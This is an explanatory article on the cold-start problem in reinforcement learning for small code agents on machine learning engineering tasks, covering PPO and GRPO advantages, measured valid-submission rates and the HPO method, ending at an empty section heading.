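# The cold-start problem in reinforcement learning for code agents, and partial-progress rewards

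## Code agents, reinforcement learning and valid submissions

A code agent is a language model that carries out tasks by writing and running programs. Reinforcement learning trains such a model on its own attempts: the model tries a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. This works only if some attempts score better than others. Early in training, a small model's attempts often all score the same because nearly all of its programs crash or leave no usable output. Researchers call this the cold-start problem. Machine learning engineering is a hard case because the agent has to write a program that loads a dataset, trains a predictive model on it and saves the predictions in a prescribed format before anyone can measure how good the predictions are.

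### The pizza task

One task of this kind is random-acts-of-pizza, from Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions. People on a Reddit forum ask strangers to buy them a pizza, and entrants predict from each request whether it succeeded. The dataset is small, with about 5,000 records according to *Random acts of pizza* (2014), one entrant's account of the competition. The task later became one of the 75 competitions in *MLE-bench*, a benchmark for AI agents from OpenAI (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024). Each competition has a description, a dataset, grading code and a snapshot of the human leaderboard. Kaggle often keeps its test answers private, so in those cases the OpenAI team made new test sets from the public training data.

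Two studies of training on this task matter most for the cold-start problem. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (ICLR 2026), Yang, He-Yueya and Liang trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open-weight model with about three billion parameters, on the pizza task and, separately, on eleven others from MLE-bench. A student's final report for Stanford's *CS 224R Deep Reinforcement Learning*, written after the conference version of that paper, reproduces part of the work on the pizza task alone and starts from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, a related model specialised for code. "Starting model" is a more accurate term for these two than "base model", the usual term in papers for a model before reinforcement learning, because both had already been trained to follow instructions.

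The prompt that Yang and colleagues used for the pizza task fits on a page. It contains an instruction to solve the problem by training a model, the location of train.json and test.json, the evaluation metric, a list of installed software packages and a warning that there is no internet access. The required output is a file named submission.csv with two columns, the identifier of each request and the predicted probability that the request earned a pizza. The prompt then gives a sample record from the test file, with the text of a request and facts about the account that posted it.

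The model responds with a plan of three to five sentences and one block of Python code, in at most 1,024 tokens (word fragments). An example in the paper is 29 lines long. The program loads both files and converts the text of each request into a thousand numbers that reflect which words it contains. It then trains a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees) on the training requests, predicts a probability for each test request and writes the submission file.

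The program then runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. If it writes a submission.csv in the right format, the grader compares the predictions with the real outcomes and returns the area under the ROC curve. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen successful request received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a file with the same probability in every row scores 0.5.

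The data for the pizza task include a field, "giver_username_if_known", that gives away the outcome and makes perfect prediction trivial. OpenAI's *mle bench* code repository lists this as a known issue, and the maintainers write that the competition should be dropped. The sample record in Yang and colleagues' prompt contains the field. The 29-line program never reads it, but a pizza score close to 1 would be a reason to suspect the leak before crediting the model with good engineering.

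### The training loop

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from prompt to final output. Training repeats the same four steps over and over:

1. The model samples a batch of responses, with enough randomness that one prompt yields many different programs.
2. Sandboxes execute the programs.
3. The grader scores whatever the programs produced, and a reward function converts each result into a single number, the reward.
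4. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, and the adjusted model writes the next batch.

Yang and colleagues trained with batches of 128 until the reward levelled off, which took one to three days per task on eight A100 graphics processors. In about half of the prompts, they asked the model for a solution from scratch, and in the rest they gave it an earlier solution to improve. Their training loop starts more programs than it needs and updates the model as soon as enough have finished, so fast programs appear in the batches more often than slow ones. To offset this, they multiply each rollout's contribution to the update by its program's running time.

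Step 4 rests on the policy gradient. For a single response to a single prompt it is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\hat{A}(s,a)\right]$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $s$ for the prompt and $a$ for the response, which consists of the plan and the program. The policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives response $a$ to prompt $s$. $J(\theta)$ is the model's expected reward, and $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a quantity fastest. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over sampled rollouts. $\hat{A}(s,a)$ is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the rollout's reward was than expected.

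The gradient of the log-probability is the change to the weights that would make this program more likely. The advantage scales this change and, if negative, reverses it, which makes the program less likely. If the advantage is zero, the rollout contributes nothing to the update, however long its program took to run.

### The advantage in PPO and GRPO

The formula leaves open what "expected" means, and the two algorithms in common use estimate it differently.

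Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. It trains a second model, the critic, to predict the reward while the response is still incomplete. The general estimator combines the critic's successive predictions and has two settings that discount later rewards and predictions. Yang and colleagues, who used PPO, set both to 1. The intermediate predictions then cancel, and for a reward that arrives only at the end the advantage at token $t$ is

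$$\hat{A}_t = R - V(s_t)$$

where $R$ is the final reward and $V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction from the prompt and the tokens written so far. If the critic predicts 0.2 and the program earns 0.6, the advantage is 0.4. PPO also restrains each update. Once the probability of a token has moved by more than a set fraction in the direction the advantage favours, the algorithm removes the incentive to move it further. The fraction was 20% in Yang and colleagues' runs.

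A critic is expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, points out that the critic is typically about as large as the model in training, and that accurate predictions at every token are hard to learn when only the last token receives a reward. GRPO does without one. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and uses the group's own average as the expectation:

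$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$A_i$ is the advantage of rollout $i$, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards in the group spread. Every token in the rollout gets the same advantage, so if a program crashes on its last line, its correct first twenty lines become less likely along with the faulty one. GRPO keeps PPO's limit on large updates. *ThinkPrior* (2026) notes that GRPO is still widely used for training on automatically checked answers, and the Stanford course report uses it in place of PPO.

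Suppose the model makes four attempts at the pizza task. The table shows each attempt's advantage under two reward functions, one that gives 1 for any valid file and one that equals the grader's score.

| Rollout | Reward for validity | Advantage | Reward equal to score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes while loading the data | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.97 |
| Writes a file with a wrong column name | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.97 |
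| Valid file, same probability in every row | 1 | +1.00 | 0.50 | +0.65 |
| Valid file from a trained classifier | 1 | +1.00 | 0.70 | +1.30 |

In the last two columns, the mean reward is 0.30 and the standard deviation is about 0.31, so the best rollout's advantage is (0.70 − 0.30) / 0.31, or about 1.3. The standard deviations here use the sum of squared deviations divided by four. Some software divides by three, which shrinks every advantage in the table by about 13%. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice, group size and the diversity of the rewards among the things that affect the estimate. Implementations usually also add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

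Dividing by the standard deviation matters when successes are rare. With the validity reward, a valid file has an advantage of 1.73 if it is the only one among four attempts, and 1.00 if two of the four are valid. Some researchers regard this as a bias and drop the division. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, points out that prompts with many failures and a few successes then count for less, though they may be valuable to learn from. If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero with or without the division.

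### Validity and task score

A submission is valid if the output file exists, has the required format and is acceptable to the grader, however poor its predictions. The task score measures how good a valid submission is. An agent has to learn both to produce valid submissions and to score well, but the first reward function in the table rewards only validity. It gives the constant file and the trained classifier the same advantage, so training on it does not favour real modelling. The second reward function gives them different advantages, but only after some rollouts are valid.

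MLE-bench also separates validity from score. Agents can use a tool that checks whether a file is valid without revealing its score, and Chan and colleagues report the rates of submissions, valid submissions and medals separately. Their best agent, built on OpenAI's o1-preview, made a submission in 98.4% of attempts, a valid one in 82.8% and one that would have won a medal against the human leaderboard in 16.9%.

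The same paper compares GPT-4o's results in three scaffolds, which are programs that prompt a model repeatedly and run its code. With AIDE, a scaffold designed for Kaggle competitions, GPT-4o made a valid submission in 54.9% of attempts and won a medal in 8.7%. With the general-purpose OpenHands, it made valid submissions almost as often, in 52.0% of attempts, but won medals in only 4.4%, so AIDE's advantage came mostly from better predictions. The third scaffold, MLAB, did worse on both measures, with 44.3% valid submissions and a medal rate of 0.8%. These results are from 2024, and prompted frontier models have since improved greatly. By February 2026, the best entry on OpenAI's leaderboard with no declared use of leaked test labels won medals in 61.3% of attempts.

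### Sparse reward and cold start

A reward is sparse if it differs from the failing value only in rare successful rollouts. The grader's score is an example. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) write in the first version of their paper that the score is non-zero only if the code gets through every step from loading the data to making the predictions. A program whose only mistake is saving its file in the wrong place gets the same reward as one that fails to load the data.

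How sparse a reward is depends on the model as much as on the reward function. An agent that submits a valid file four times out of five often gets an informative score from the grader, while a three-billion-parameter model that rarely submits a valid file almost always gets the failing score. The cold start is the early phase of training in which valid submissions are too rare to learn from.

*S-GRPO* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, uses "cold-start problem" in this sense, for a starting model so unlikely to give a valid response that whole groups of rollouts fail. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) similarly uses "cold-start regimes" for settings in which the model initially fails. The usage in *Structure Over Scale* (2026) is a little broader, covering any reinforcement learning that begins without supervised fine-tuning (training on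 example solutions).

Another group of papers uses "cold start" for the remedy, which is fine-tuning a model on worked examples before reinforcement learning. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), "cold start data" are the small set of long worked examples used for this fine-tuning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) follows this usage and reports that about half of the papers it tabulates "skip a cold start", meaning that they go straight to reinforcement learning. *InftyThink+* (2026) likewise has an experiment "without cold start", in which the model receives no worked examples first. A model trained this way is the most exposed to a cold start in the other sense, a phase in which almost every attempt fails. "Supervised warm start" is a less confusing name for the fine-tuning, and it reserves "cold start" for that phase.

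## Why starting models almost never produce a valid submission

The severity of a cold start depends on how often the starting model writes a program that works from beginning to end. On two machine learning engineering tasks, models with three or four billion parameters succeeded between zero and about 4% of the time when given one attempt. Much larger models given many attempts usually succeed, though not on every task.

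### The chain of steps

A program for the pizza task has to complete nine steps, and if an error occurs at any of them, the grader has nothing to score.

| Step | Example of an error on the pizza task |
|---|---|
| Parse | The last line lacks a closing bracket, so Python rejects the whole file before running the first line |
| Import packages | The program imports a package that the sandbox lacks |
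| Find and load the data | It looks for train.csv, but the file is train.json |
| Build features | It joins word counts and account statistics that are stored in incompatible kinds of array |
| Train | It passes raw text to a classifier that accepts only numbers |
| Predict | It builds a new vocabulary from the test requests, so the test data have a different number of columns from the training data |
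| Write the file | It prints the predictions but never saves them |
| Match the format | It names the second column "prediction" instead of "requester_received_pizza" |
| Finish in time | It tries so many model settings that the sandbox stops it |

Better programs often carry more of these risks. One program that Yang and colleagues obtained after training scored 0.66 on the pizza task. It joins nine account statistics to the thousand word features, which adds another chance of an error, and it tries 96 combinations of settings on three splits of the data, which means training 288 random forests. The program took 115 seconds to run. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allowed 90 seconds per execution when training models on very small datasets. That limit would have stopped this program before it wrote its file.

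Even agents that reach the last steps often fail there. In the original MLE-bench tests, GPT-4o with the AIDE scaffold wrote a submission file in 70.7% of attempts, but more than a fifth of those files were invalid.

Let $p_i$ be the probability that a program passes step $i$, given that it has passed all the steps before it. The probability that it passes all $n$ steps is

$$P(\text{valid}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

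If a program had to pass six independent steps, with a 50% chance of passing each, it would succeed once in 64 tries, or about 1.6% of the time. In one test in the Stanford course report, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct had the same rate, with 2 valid submissions from 128 programs.

The match is only an illustration. In a larger test of the same model, 8 of 1,024 programs were valid, or one in 128, which would correspond to seven steps at even odds. Nine steps with a 63% chance each would also give one in 64, as would one very hard step among eight easy ones. The steps of a real program are also not independent. A model that has memorised a standard recipe for text classification tends to get several steps right together, while a wrong idea of how the data file is organised can cause errors in loading, feature building and prediction.

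Models that make few mistakes also fail often, because the success rates of the steps multiply. If a submission takes nine steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, only 39% of submissions are valid. For 95% of submissions to be valid, each step has to succeed about 99.4% of the time.

### Measured rates for small models

The Stanford course report measured how often four small models produced valid submissions before any training. It used the pizza task and plant-pathology, a Kaggle competition on recognising diseases in photographs of apple leaves.

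| Starting model | Pizza | Plant-pathology |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0 of 1,024 (0.0%) | 0 of 128 (0.0%) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct | 8 of 1,024 (0.8%) | 3 of 128 (2.3%) |
| Nemotron-Mini-4B-Instruct | 21 of 1,024 (2.1%) | 0 of 128 (0.0%) |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 42 of 1,024 (4.1%) | 0 of 128 (0.0%) |

The student chose Qwen2.5-Coder for the main experiments because it was the only model with valid submissions on both tasks, although Phi-4-mini produced them five times as often on the pizza task. The plant-pathology column is weak evidence for a difference between the models, because a model with a true rate as high as 2.3% would still have a 5% chance of producing nothing valid in 128 attempts. The pizza column is stronger evidence because Qwen3-4B produced no valid submissions in 1,024 attempts, which suggests a true rate below about 0.3%. It was therefore worse at this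 task than Phi-4-mini, though it is not clear why.

According to the report, the untrained Qwen model often wrote plausible code, but the code failed to parse, crashed while running or did not create a proper submission. Valid submissions were rare and did not necessarily involve any machine learning. One gave every request the same probability and scored 0.5.

The report does not count failures by step, but running times suggest that most of the early programs stopped before they reached the slow step, training a model. In a training run with Phi-4-mini, the average program ran for 2.7 seconds when 3.1% of submissions were valid and for 64 seconds when 91.4% were. Part of the increase could also come from a change in the kind of model the programs trained.

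### How Yang and colleagues chose their tasks

Yang, He-Yueya and Liang trained on 12 of the 75 tasks in MLE-bench. According to the first version of their paper, they chose tasks for which Qwen2.5-3B, before training, could produce a valid solution in a batch of 128 samples, "for RL to make any progress". In the conference version, they add that they wanted to study improvement at machine learning engineering, and that getting the format right is a matter of general coding and instruction following.

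On every task they report, therefore, the starting model had already succeeded at least once. If one program in 128 is valid, a batch of 128 has a 63% chance of containing at least one success. If one in a thousand is valid, the chance falls to 12%. The rule thus favours tasks on which the starting model succeeds about 1% of the time or more. The average improvements over the 12 tasks do not show what the same training would do on a task where the starting model never succeeds.

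The paper also gives limited computing power as a reason for the small number of tasks, so we can't conclude that the model failed on all of the other 63. Passing the selection test did not guarantee regular successes either. In one training run on plant-pathology, the model never produced a valid solution.

The course report applies a similar filter to models instead of tasks. Its main experiments use a model that had already succeeded on the pizza task, not Qwen3-4B, which failed all 1,024 attempts.

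### Causes of invalid submissions

A low rate of valid submissions can come from the model's lack of programming skill or from how the experimenters ask for the program and run it.

The prompt for the pizza task already contains information about files and formats, so a lack of that information is the easiest cause of failure to discount. Yet Yang and colleagues write in an appendix that the untrained model generally needed about 128 samples to produce a valid submission. An agent that has to find the files itself faces an extra step.

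The length limit is harder to assess. The 1,024-token limit in Yang and colleagues' runs applied to the prompt as well as the response. Code cut off by the limit will usually fail to parse. The short pizza program fits, but a program that loads photographs, defines a neural network and trains it normally needs more code. The limit on the prompt also restricts how much the model can learn about the data before writing, and the sample record in the pizza prompt breaks off partway through. By comparison, Zhou and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens for each response and 50,000 for the input when they tested models on MLE-Dojo, a collection of Kaggle tasks for training and testing agents.

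A third cause is that the model has no chance to debug. A human programmer can run a new program, read the error message and fix the mistake, but a model with only one response must get all nine steps right the first time. A second try does not necessarily help small models, however. Yang and colleagues showed the model its failed executions and noticed "limited self-debugging abilities in small models". In the course report, prompting Qwen2.5-Coder as an agent produced 1 valid submission in 96 attempts, about the same rate as before.

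Making many new attempts can help even a model that cannot debug. AIDE writes program after program and keeps the best one. In 24-hour runs on the pizza task, Yang and colleagues counted an average of 317 programs per run. If each program independently had a one in 128 chance of being valid, a run of 317 would have a 92% chance of producing at least one valid submission. The validity rate for an agent that searches for 24 hours is therefore not comparable with the rate for single programs. This also helps explain how Yang and colleagues got a score on all 12 tasks by running the untrained three-billion-parameter model inside AIDE, even though the model rarely wrote a valid program in one response.

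Models sometimes fail because they don't follow instructions. The model may leave out the code block, or it may write a correct program but ignore the scaffold's rules for running code and submitting results. Zhou and colleagues showed how large this effect can be by fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on recorded sessions of Claude 4.5 Sonnet solving tasks, then testing it on MLE-Dojo with two scaffolds. With MLE-Agent, the benchmark's own scaffold, the fine-tuned model made valid submissions on 3.2% of tasks, down from 27.4% before fine-tuning. With AIDE, it made them on 62.9%. Since the model and tasks were the same, missing programming knowledge cannot explain the gap. AIDE's repeated search probably explains part of it, but it does not explain why fine-tuning hurt so much more with MLE-Agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the model's dependence on the scaffold used in the recorded sessions.

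Lack of coding skill is still a cause, especially with unfamiliar kinds of data. Yang and colleagues write in the first version of their paper that the small model has difficulty even loading the images correctly on tasks such as plant-pathology. For longer programs, some researchers have another model write the working code. In *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Tian and Yang (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to propose changes that would speed up the training of a small language model, a task with tens of thousands of tokens of code. A separate frontier model implemented the changes. This avoids most of the failure chain, but the four-billion-parameter model does not learn to write the code itself.

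### A task on which larger models failed

Invalid submissions are not always a sign of a weak model. On the detecting-insults task, which asks for a classifier of insulting comments, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o all failed to make a valid submission in three runs inside AIDE, according to the MLE-bench results that Yang and colleagues used for comparison. GPT-4o also failed in 100-hour runs.

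GPT-4o succeeded on the same task with two other scaffolds, scoring 0.867 with OpenHands and 0.749 with MLAB. In their own runs, Yang and colleagues scored 0.870 with untrained Qwen2.5-3B in AIDE, the scaffold in which the larger models had failed. Qwen2.5-3B is more than a hundred times smaller than one of those models, Llama 3.1 405B. Yang and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the pattern suggests a problem in how the original runs combined AIDE with this task, so better programming skill alone might not have helped.

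### Validity rates in 2026

Agents built on strong models now make valid submissions on most tasks. The table shows results from Zhou and colleagues for models without further training. The first three result columns cover MLE-bench Lite, the 22 easiest tasks of MLE-bench, and the last two cover 62 tasks from MLE-Dojo. In ReAct, the model writes code, sees the output and tries again, and it can call a tool that scores its submission. AIRA, another scaffold, searches over many programs. A dash means no result was reported.

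| Model | Lite, ReAct | Lite, AIDE | Lite, AIRA | MLE-Dojo, MLE-Agent | MLE-Dojo, AIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95.5% | – | – | 91.9% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 90.9% | – | – | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.8% | – | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 68.2% | 95.5% | 86.4% | 71.0% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.7% | 100% | 100% | 27.4% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.2% | – | – | – | – |

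Each task on MLE-bench Lite counts for 4.5 percentage points, so the three Qwen models are practically tied in the first column. The scaffold matters more than model size here. Qwen3-14B made a valid submission on every Lite task with AIDE or AIRA, but on just over a quarter of the MLE-Dojo tasks with MLE-Agent.

*Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026) reports an average valid submission rate of 95.6% for an agent called ML-Master 2.0 on the full MLE-bench, including its harder tasks. Other leading systems have about the same rate. Only valid submissions can win medals, so an agent's medal rate is a lower limit on its valid submission rate. On Chan and colleagues' leaderboard, a February 2026 entry that combines several frontier models won medals in 77.8% of attempts overall and 71.1% on the high-complexity tasks. The leaderboard flags this entry for known leakage, which casts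 doubt on the quality of its predictions, but its files still had to be valid.

*Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) gives agents at most 50 steps and one hour per task, whereas agents on the leaderboard typically have 24 hours. It leaves out the 15 high-complexity tasks because agents "consistently struggle to produce a valid submission within the time limit".

Medium-sized models start with a valid-submission rate well above zero, but they can be unreliable during training. Zhou and colleagues trained the three Qwen3 models on synthetic tasks with tiny datasets. The 8B model's valid-submission rate swung between about 10% and 80%, and the 14B model reached 100% only occasionally. The 30B model rose quickly to nearly 100% and stayed there. When models of this size have several turns to fix their errors, many early rollouts already receive a real score.

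The cold start is therefore mainly a problem for models of about four billion parameters or fewer that must write a complete program in one response. Newer models of this size may handle more tasks. Tian and Yang trained Qwen3.5-4B on all 22 tasks of MLE-bench Lite, without limiting training to tasks the starting model could already solve. However, their main results are scores from training, and we can't tell from them how rare valid submissions were at the start.

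## Why a batch of failures teaches the model nothing

At the success rates measured for small models, many batches contain no valid submission. If every failure earns the same reward, such a batch has no reward differences for the training algorithm to learn from, so the model barely changes. This follows from the formulas for the advantage.

### Equal rewards in GRPO

Suppose GRPO samples a group of $G$ rollouts and each one earns the same reward $c$. The group's mean is then also $c$, its standard deviation is zero, and the advantage of every rollout is

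$$A_i = \frac{c - c}{0 + \delta} = 0$$

where $\delta$ is the small constant in the denominator. None of the $G$ rollouts therefore contributes to the update. *BV-Blend* (2026) proves this for any value of $c$. A harsher reward for failure therefore makes no difference to an all-fail group: the advantages are zero whether every program earns 0 or every program earns −10. Only differences between rewards matter, which is why rewarding failed programs for the workflow steps they complete can restart learning.

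The update as a whole may not be exactly zero, because GRPO's original objective also penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the starting model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examines this effect on 190 mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B either always or never solved in 512 attempts, where the advantages vanished and the penalty dominated the updates. The penalty contains no information about the task. It also has no effect at the first step if the reference is the starting model, because the two models are then identical.

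The problem also affects methods other than GRPO. According to *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a prompt with no correct rollout contributes no gradient under REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, or RLOO, which compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others.

### PPO and the constant critic

PPO compares each reward with the critic's prediction instead of a group average, so it takes longer to stall. The critic learns by minimising the squared difference between its prediction and the final reward (*EasyPPO*, 2026). If invalid programs earn −10 and the critic initially predicts 0, every rollout in an all-fail batch has an advantage of −10, and the update lowers the probability of every program in the batch.

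This push has no useful direction. The probabilities of all possible responses must sum to one, so for any constant $k$

$$\mathbb{E}\left[k\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right] = k\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = k\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The gradient contributions cancel on average, leaving only noise in a finite batch. As the critic improves, it moves toward predicting −10 at every token, which minimizes its squared error. The advantage $R - V(s_t)$ is then −10 − (−10) = 0 throughout the program.

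Changing how PPO combines the critic's predictions does not avoid this. *CDE* (2025) gives the general formula for the advantage when the reward arrives only at the last token. Without discounting, the advantage is a weighted sum of the changes between successive predictions and the gap between the last prediction and the reward. If every attempt gets the same reward and the critic always predicts it, every term is zero, and so is the advantage.

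Algorithms that keep penalizing failures can make the model worse. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* describes a method that weights failed samples heavily as the probability of failure approaches 1. The model's responses degenerated into repeated characters, and its success rate stayed at zero. The paper also tested two methods that assign credit to each step based on how often attempts continued from that step succeed, but these also need some continuations to succeed. None of these methods enabled the model to solve the paper's hard task, Degree-10-Path-10.

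### Group size and the odds of a success

Let $p$ be the probability that a rollout succeeds. Under a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a group of $G$ independent rollouts gives no signal if all of them succeed or all of them fail. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the probability of this as

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

During a cold start the first term is negligible, so the chance of a useful group is about $1 - (1-p)^G$. In the smaller of the two pizza tests, Qwen2.5-Coder produced 2 valid submissions in 128 attempts. At that rate, a group of 8 has a 12% chance of containing at least one valid submission, and a group of 128 has an 87% chance.

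| Valid-submission rate | Group of 4 | Group of 8 | Group of 16 | Group of 64 | Group of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% | 12% |
| 1 in 128 (Qwen2.5-Coder, larger test) | 3% | 6% | 12% | 39% | 63% |
| 1 in 64 (Qwen2.5-Coder, smaller test) | 6% | 12% | 22% | 63% | 87% |
| 1 in 24 (Phi-4-mini) | 15% | 28% | 49% | 93% | 99.5% |

When the success rate is small, doubling the group size raises the chance that a group contains a success almost as much as doubling the success rate. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026) points out that larger groups take more compute and do not change how rarely the model samples a success. At a success rate of one in 64, the model needs 64 rollouts per valid submission on average, however the experimenters group them. Sixteen groups of eight have the same 87% chance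 of containing at least one valid submission as a single group of 128, but the grouping changes the failures' advantages. In the groups of eight, most failures have an advantage of zero because their whole group failed, while in a group of 128 with one success, all 127 failures have a small negative advantage.

In machine learning engineering, each rollout also requires running a program. At the average running times in the Phi-4-mini training run described earlier, 128 rollouts take about six minutes of sandbox time early in training and more than two hours once most submissions are valid, although sandboxes can run in parallel. Large groups therefore need fairly little sandbox time during the cold start, as long as failing programs crash early instead of running until they hit the time limit.

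### How often groups give no signal

In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026) trained LLaMA-3.2-1B with GRPO on 200 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark, with four attempts per problem and a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. During training, 83% of rollouts scored zero and 74% of groups had no advantage to learn from. The reward stayed near zero for about the first 600 steps.

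The 74% may include some groups where all four attempts were correct, but the two figures show that failures cluster. If every rollout had the same 17% chance of success, all four would fail in only about 47% of groups. The real share is much higher, probably because the model fails some problems nearly every time and failures were most common early on. An average success rate can make a training set look more informative than it is.

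The model eventually improved to a training accuracy of about 40%. Groups in which every attempt failed can't have caused this, so the improvement must have begun with occasional successes on some of the 200 problems. An agent trained only on the pizza task has no easier problems to learn from.

In mathematics, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) report in *GHPO* that a somewhat larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, failed to solve 52% of the roughly 900,000 competition problems in NuminaMath-1.5. They infer that smaller models would get no useful gradient from over half of the dataset. This estimate is rough, because a model that fails a problem once may still solve it in one of eight attempts. They also give more direct evidence from training, where all eight attempts still failed on about 60% of the problems in a batch well into the run. They add that the number of useful problems varies from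 batch to batch, which makes the updates noisier.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-fail problems at a checkpoint and the model's relative performance. This is weak evidence that all-fail groups hold a model back, because a worse model will fail more problems whatever made it worse.

### One or two successes in a batch

A batch with only one valid submission gives an unreliable signal. If one attempt in 64 produces a valid submission, a batch of 128 attempts has none 13% of the time and exactly one 27% of the time, so in about two batches out of five the model learns from at most one success. If the one successful program predicts the same probability for every pizza request, the update also makes the model more likely to write programs that do this.

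*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) notes that dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantage of a rare correct rollout grow as $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, where $p$ is the success rate in the group. A single success has an advantage of 2.6 in a group of 8 and 11.3 in a group of 128. The paper drops the division because it regards this growth as a source of instability. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) instead amplifies the advantage of correct responses to hard prompts because such responses are difficult to obtain. Both choices are defensible because a rare success is valuable evidence, but a large step based on one program can also reinforce its accidental features.

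The limit on updates in PPO and GRPO reduces the risk of a large step but slows learning from unusual programs. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University about training Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics, gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.01. With the usual limit of 20%, the incentive to raise that probability stops at 0.012. If a valid submission depends on a column name that the model writes 1% of the time, raising that probability to 50% would take more than 20 increases of this size, each from a batch that contains a success. *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 28%.

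### Negative updates and HPO

Rare successes also mean that most of the non-zero advantages are negative. Sana, Piovesan and colleagues (2026), in *HPO*, derive how large the imbalance is. With a binary reward, a rollout has a positive advantage if it succeeds and at least one other rollout in its group fails. It has a negative advantage if it fails and at least one other succeeds. The probabilities are

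$$p_+ = p\left(1 - p^{G-1}\right), \qquad p_- = (1-p)\left(1 - (1-p)^{G-1}\right)$$

At a success rate of one in 64 and a group size of 8, about 1.6% of rollouts have a positive advantage, 10.3% have a negative one and 88% have an advantage of zero, which gives 6.6 negative terms for each positive one. Larger groups are more likely to contain a success, but they also increase this imbalance, to about 54 to 1 in groups of 128.

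Failures outnumber successes, but the positive and negative weights cancel because advantages in a group sum to zero by construction. If one of eight rollouts succeeds, its advantage before any division is +0.875, and the seven failures have −0.125 each, or −0.875 together. The negative weight may still do harm because it also falls on the correct lines of failed programs. Sana and colleagues similarly worry that abundant failures suppress partly useful attempts.

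Hysteretic Policy Optimization (HPO) changes GRPO in three ways. It leaves out the division by the standard deviation. It divides each rollout's contribution by the average response length in the batch instead of the rollout's own length, so that long failures are no longer penalized less per token. It also multiplies every negative advantage by a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. An adaptive version, A-HPO, sets $\alpha$ to the number of positive advantages in the batch divided by the number of negative ones, so $\alpha$ rises as successes become more common. It is capped at 1 and had a minimum of 0.4 in the experiments.

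The main test was TeleLogs, a set of problems about finding the cause of faults in 5G networks. The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct after supervised fine-tuning, with eight rollouts per prompt.

| Method | Final reward | Average response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.73 | 729 |
| HPO, α = 0 (successes only) | 0.71 | 16 |
| HPO, α = 0.2 | 0.77 | 225 |
| HPO, α = 0.4 | 0.76 | 471 |
| HPO, α = 0.6 | 0.83 | 653 |
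| HPO, α = 0.8 | 0.82 | 715 |
| HPO, α = 1 (full negative weight) | 0.72 | 696 |
| A-HPO | 0.84 | 686 |

With $\alpha = 1$, HPO did no better than GRPO, so the new length rule alone does not explain the gain. Ignoring failures altogether also did no better, and the responses shrank to short guesses.

The results on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, are mixed. With four numbers, A-HPO took a three-billion-parameter Llama model to a reward of 0.54 after 200 steps, against 0.40 for GRPO, but both reached 0.58 after 1,000 steps. On Qwen2.5-7B, A-HPO kept its lead, 0.65 to 0.58. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, A-HPO was slightly behind GRPO after 200 steps, 0.17 to 0.19, and slightly ahead after 1,000, 0.23 to 0.20, even though this model had the fewest successes on the task and so should have benefited most.

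The reasoning behind the adaptive rule is also weaker than these results. It assumes that positive and negative samples have gradients of similar average size, but when successes are rare, each positive advantage is much larger in magnitude than each negative one. Down-weighting the negatives therefore makes the update favour successes instead of balancing the two. Sana and colleagues call the rule a heuristic, and favouring successes may well be useful. But the rule cannot start the learning, because every advantage in an all-fail group is zero and remains zero when multiplied by $\alpha$.

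### Discarding uniform groups

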